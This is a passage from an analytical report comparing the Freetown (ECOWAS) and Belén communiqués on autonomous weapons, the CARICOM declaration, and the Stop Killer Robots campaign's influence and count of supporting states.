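Sierra Leone was the only ECOWAS state with an individual reply in the Secretary-General's report. Nigeria appeared only as a co-author of the draft CCW protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted the Freetown Communiqué as a separate submission from ECOWAS, but the report includes it in Sierra Leone's reply. Later that year, Sierra Leone was again the only ECOWAS country among the 16 sponsors named on the draft of the UN General Assembly's second resolution.

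The other governments have been quiet but not hostile. No West African state voted against the resolutions of 2024 and 2026. Mali, which had opposed an earlier one, may have abstained or been absent.

Sierra Leone was also the only ECOWAS state to join the 42-state statement of September 2025 on the Geneva working group's draft. This is partly because some ECOWAS members do not belong to the CCW, as Gberie had pointed out. He held the conference partly to bring those countries into the debate. But Benin, Senegal and Togo are parties to the CCW and did not join the statement. Nigeria did not join either, despite its work on the draft protocol.

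Lack of staff may explain this better than a change of mind. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, found that many small states in the Global South struggle to follow the CCW talks because they have few experts and little money. A mission with a handful of diplomats may never have time to ask its capital for permission to join a statement on a technical draft. Still, the delegates in Freetown had promised to advance common positions, and 17 months later the region did not take one on the draft.

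As far as is known, the African Union has not adopted the continental position that Bah proposed. In 2025 the Government of Sierra Leone reminded the First Committee that the Union's Peace and Security Council had called for a continental strategy on illicit firearms and "emerging weapons systems". Those subjects are much broader than autonomous weapons, and such a strategy need not support a treaty.

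ECOWAS has had more pressing concerns. When its leaders met in Sierra Leone in July 2026, they discussed a border dispute with Guinea, terrorism in the Sahel and a regional counterterrorism brigade, according to Xinhua's *Regional leaders push peace, border stability at ECOWAS summit in Sierra Leone* (2026), which does not mention autonomous weapons. But Alghali, who presided over the adoption of the Freetown Communiqué, has been appointed ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. She is now well placed to revive the search for a common position if the member states want one.

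## How the Belén and Freetown texts compare

The Freetown delegates cited the Belén Communiqué and repeated its call for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, but gave different reasons. The Freetown commitments do not specify which weapons to ban, and the Belén text probably doesn't either.

The table lists the main points of each text. The Belén column draws on long quotations published by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham through Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and on the summary in The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*. The Freetown column comes from the communiqué itself, ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

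| | Belén, February 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Latin American and Caribbean states, usually counted as 33 | "Representatives of ECOWAS Member States", without a list |
| Main commitment | "Collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument | "Support the urgent negotiation" of one |
| Human control | "Paramount", to prevent further dehumanisation of war and ensure accountability | "Critical" for meeting ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations |
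| Harms | Threats to peace and security, dehumanisation of war, social and humanitarian effects | Arms trafficking, terrorism, arms races, escalation, unequal development |
| Legal sources | Law of war, human rights law, UN Charter, Martens Clause | Law of war, human rights law, international criminal law, African precedents |
| Forum | The CCW and "other multilateral fora" | None |
| Deadline | No specific roadmap, according to Article 36 | None |
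| Follow-up | More regional talks, possible recommendations | Work towards a common regional position |

### Legal status and wording

Both communiqués are political promises rather than legally binding agreements. A joint communiqué can be a binding agreement if its terms and circumstances show that the governments intended one, as the International Court of Justice accepted in 1978 in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed. Nobody has suggested that the Belén or Freetown communiqué meets this test. A promise to "promote" or "support" negotiations is too vague for a court to enforce, and the Freetown text makes no provision for signature or ratification.

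The texts could still matter in legal argument, because customary law grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. In Belén the governments wanted to respond to the new threats by "developing and strengthening" the law, and in Freetown the delegates wanted "new legally binding rules". Both implied that existing law is not enough, which contradicts Russia's position but also makes it harder to argue that custom already forbids any of these weapons.

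The governments in Belén promised slightly more than those in Freetown, because they agreed to promote negotiations rather than support them. A state can support negotiations simply by voting for a resolution, but to promote them it has to persuade other states. The Belén text also refers to "autonomy in weapons systems", which could cover an autonomous mode in a tank that a crew normally operates. The Freetown text refers to "autonomous weapons systems", and a government could argue that such a tank is not one. Human Rights Watch (2021) avoided this problem by defining the scope of its proposed treaty by function. The treaty would cover any system in which sensor processing, not a person, determines what to attack.

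### Different reasons for the same request

The governments in Belén wrote that emerging technologies "raise new questions about the role of humans in warfare", and that human control was needed to ensure "individual accountability and state responsibility". These are separate kinds of liability. A court can convict a commander of a war crime, and a state can owe compensation for what its forces did even if no individual is guilty. Autonomous weapons mainly threaten individual accountability, because a prosecutor usually has to show what the accused knew or intended, while a state normally remains responsible for its army's weapons however they work.

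The governments also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific law covers a case. The clause dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where states disagreed about civilians who took up arms against an invader. The great powers wanted to treat them as unlawful fighters, whom an army could execute on capture, while smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. The clause was a compromise, named after the Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens.

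Human Rights Watch (2025) argued at the UN consultations in New York that the Martens clause legally obliges states to take ethical concerns into account. It reasoned, in discussing the principles of humanity, that people treat one another humanely because they feel compassion, which a machine cannot feel. Some lawyers think the clause only reminds states that customary law continues to apply alongside treaties, while others think it stops a state from treating the lack of a ban as permission. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude from it that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from citing the clause as a reason to negotiate a treaty than from relying on it instead of a treaty.

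The Freetown delegates also mentioned meaningful human control, but devoted more of their preamble to the spread of weapons. They wrote that "inadequate international regulation of arms traffic" had worsened conflict and terrorism in West Africa. They shared the fear of Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, that autonomous weapons would reach criminals and armed groups. An arms race could follow, and the resulting insecurity could undermine the region's economic and political integration. But none of their four commitments mentions sales or transfers, so a treaty that regulated only the use of these weapons could satisfy the text.

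They also wrote that AI could support economic growth if it were equitably developed and shared, but might otherwise reinforce existing inequalities. Governments that hope to gain from civilian AI have a reason to want rules that apply only to weapons.

The Freetown list of laws to strengthen includes international criminal law, under which courts try individuals. This may be because Freetown was the seat of the Special Court for Sierra Leone. The court convicted Liberia's former president, Charles Taylor, of aiding atrocities in Sierra Leone's civil war, partly by supplying arms to the rebels.

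Each group presented its request as part of a regional tradition. The Belén text recalls that Latin American and Caribbean leaders proclaimed their region a zone of peace in Havana in 2014, and that some of the region's governments had already helped propose a sixth CCW protocol. The Freetown text cites two African documents from 2021. In one, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights drew attention to the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons. In the other, the African Group of states told the GGE that it wanted a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, which was also the central request at Freetown three years later.

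The Freetown delegates also noted UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a treaty and repeated his description of what it should ban and regulate, but they left out his 2026 deadline. Because the communiqué names no forum or date, a government can honour it and still oppose any particular negotiation. Leaving these out probably made agreement easier among states that do not all belong to the CCW.

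The delegates' last commitment is to work towards a common regional position, which implies that none existed yet. But the same sentence continues "as articulated in the communiqué", as if the document already contained one. This ambiguity may be why Sierra Leone could present the communiqué to the UN as the agreed view of ECOWAS.

### Which weapons the treaty would ban

The campaign wants to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people. The Freetown delegates committed to "specific prohibitions" but did not say what these would be. They only noted Guterres's proposal, which would ban lethal systems that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with the law of war. The proposal contains no separate ban on targeting people.

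The Belén text does not seem to name such a ban either, judging by how its supporters used it. UNA-UK had to infer from the word "prohibitions" that the governments might want one. When Human Rights Watch (2023) addressed the GGE in March 2023, it quoted the communiqué's general call, but it cited working papers from Austria and Palestine when it asked for a ban on systems that target people. It would have had good reason to cite the communiqué's more than thirty governments if they had asked for the same ban.

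The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a more specific text between the two conferences. In early September 2023, its agency for crime and security brought governments together in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, to discuss how these weapons affect people. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the agency partnered with the campaign and Soka Gakkai International. CARICOM (2023) reported that its declaration called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The declaration also mentions autonomous weapons designed or used against persons. Like the Freetown text seven months later, it warns that criminals and terrorists could obtain autonomous weapons.

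Naming the category matters a great deal. Suppose a munition circles over a district for twenty minutes, scanning for heat signatures with the size and shape of a person. When it finds one, it begins to dive, and an operator watching on a screen has a few seconds to abort. This is an autonomous weapon even though a human can intervene, because the munition selected the target and will strike unless someone stops it.

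The campaign would ban the munition because it targets people, even if it had a sharper sensor or a longer delay. If the same munition targeted tanks, the abort button would count in its favour, but the campaign would also ask whether the operator could predict what would set it off and whether twenty minutes over that district was too long.

The munition is also clearly among the weapons CARICOM named, and a state relying on the declaration would have a strong argument for banning it. The word "used" extends the category to any such munition that a commander sends after people, even if it was built to find the heat of engines.

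Under the Belén text, governments could disagree about whether the operator has meaningful control. One might say yes, because nothing happens against the operator's will. Another could answer that a few seconds are too short to tell a soldier from a farmer, or to notice that the soldier is wounded. People also tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias), which the Future of Life Institute raised as a problem for human control of nuclear weapons. The second government has the better argument, but the text's general call for prohibitions does not oblige the first to accept it.

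The Freetown commitments leave the same disagreement open. Guterres's proposal would favour the munition's defenders, because an operator who can abort arguably provides "oversight". An army could also say the munition complies with the law of war when used over a trench line with no civilians nearby. On that reading, states would regulate the weapon and soldiers could keep using it.

The general formula of prohibitions and regulations was a useful first step, but it has become less informative as more governments have accepted it. By September 2026 even the GGE's draft followed it. Docherty welcomed that structure in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but the draft contained no ban on systems that target people.

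### Signs of the campaign's influence

The most distinctive campaign term in either text is "digital dehumanization", which appears in the Freetown preamble. Stop Killer Robots uses it to sum up the case for banning weapons that target people. The Freetown delegates, or whoever drafted the text for them, put it in a paragraph about unequal technological development, alongside prejudice and distrust, and did not use it to call for a ban.

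The phrase "meaningful human control" also came from the campaign, through Article 36, but it was widely used by 2024. African institutions had used it in 2021, so its appearance in the Freetown text reflects a decade of work on how diplomats talk about autonomous weapons more than any lobbying at the conference. "Prohibitions and regulations" is even weaker evidence of the campaign's influence, since the Red Cross and many governments also favoured combining the two.

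Much of the Freetown text probably came from Belén. The Costa Rica News reported that the governments in Belén agreed to promote negotiations, advance common positions, cooperate with international organisations, civil society and academia, and continue their regional discussions. The four Freetown commitments address almost the same points in the same order. The Freetown preamble also cites Belén, and Christian Guillermet-Fernández, who had promoted the Costa Rican conference, spoke to the ECOWAS ambassadors two weeks before they met. Any influence the campaign had on the Belén text could have reached Freetown this way, without a campaigner drafting anything there.

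If the campaign had chosen the wording of either communiqué, it would surely have included a ban on targeting people. Varella reported that on 20 February 2023, three days before the Belén conference, the campaign complained at an online CCW consultation that states' proposals did not sufficiently incorporate that ban. It may have accepted vaguer language so that more governments would agree, but in that case the governments' preferences limited what the communiqués could say.

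The CARICOM declaration is the best evidence that the campaign influenced the substance of a text, because the campaign was a formal partner in that conference and the declaration refers to weapons used against persons. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could claim as much credit. The declaration's wording is close to the ban that the ICRC's president had requested in Belén, and the ICRC's director for the Americas then urged the Caribbean states to agree a strong declaration and presented the ICRC's proposed prohibitions to them. CARICOM is also smaller than the group that met in Belén, and small groups can usually agree on more detail.

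### The campaign's count of supportive states

Stop Killer Robots counts the states that favour a treaty. Its total was 90 at the end of 2022, 117 by March 2024 and over 120 in 2025. The Belén conference and the CARICOM declaration both fell within the period of the first increase, of 27 states. The Freetown conference took place a month after the March count.

The campaign's total does not show what a government has to do to be counted as a supporter, but belonging to a group that promotes a binding instrument is evidently not enough, and neither is voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has 125 members by Docherty and Wareham's figure, had promoted a binding instrument when the campaign's total was still well below 125. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but three months later the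 campaign counted only 117 supporters.

Endorsing a regional communiqué probably counts as support for a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) lists regional declarations alongside national policy positions as forms of "joint commitments". Just after Belén, Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK said that "a clear majority of states" supported a ban. A majority of the UN's 193 members is 97, so starting from 90 states, he needed at least seven more. Belén was the obvious source, though he could also have been counting the Non-Aligned Movement.

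The campaign's total rose by only 27, so if it counted all 33 governments usually credited with the Belén text, at least six must already have been on its list. The number already listed was probably much higher. Brazil, Cuba and Mexico had wanted a treaty for years, and according to the communiqué, some of the region's governments had joined the 70-state statement of October 2022.

The most likely newcomers were Caribbean countries outside the CCW, which had had few chances to state a position. If all 14 independent members of CARICOM were new, they would account for about half the rise, and a few Latin American latecomers could add to that. Nobody can separate Belén's effect from Port of Spain's, because mostly the same Caribbean governments endorsed both texts.

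The Freetown conference can explain very little of the growth in the campaign's list of supporters, because it took place too late to affect the total of 117. If the campaign had then added all 15 ECOWAS members as new supporters, the total would have been 132, which it would probably not have described as "over 120". Either it had already counted most of them, or it did not treat the communiqué as evidence of each member's support. Not relying on the communiqué in this way would have been sensible, given the doubts about which governments attended.

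A communiqué commits a government about as much as a speech in Geneva does, so it is reasonable to count it. But it is weaker evidence of what any one government wants. A delegation with doubts can stay silent while the host adopts a text for the whole region, whereas a minister who gives a speech has to choose a position. The total also combines governments that have named weapons used against persons with governments that have asked only for unspecified prohibitions. Some of the listed supporters might therefore vote to keep the heat-seeking munition legal.
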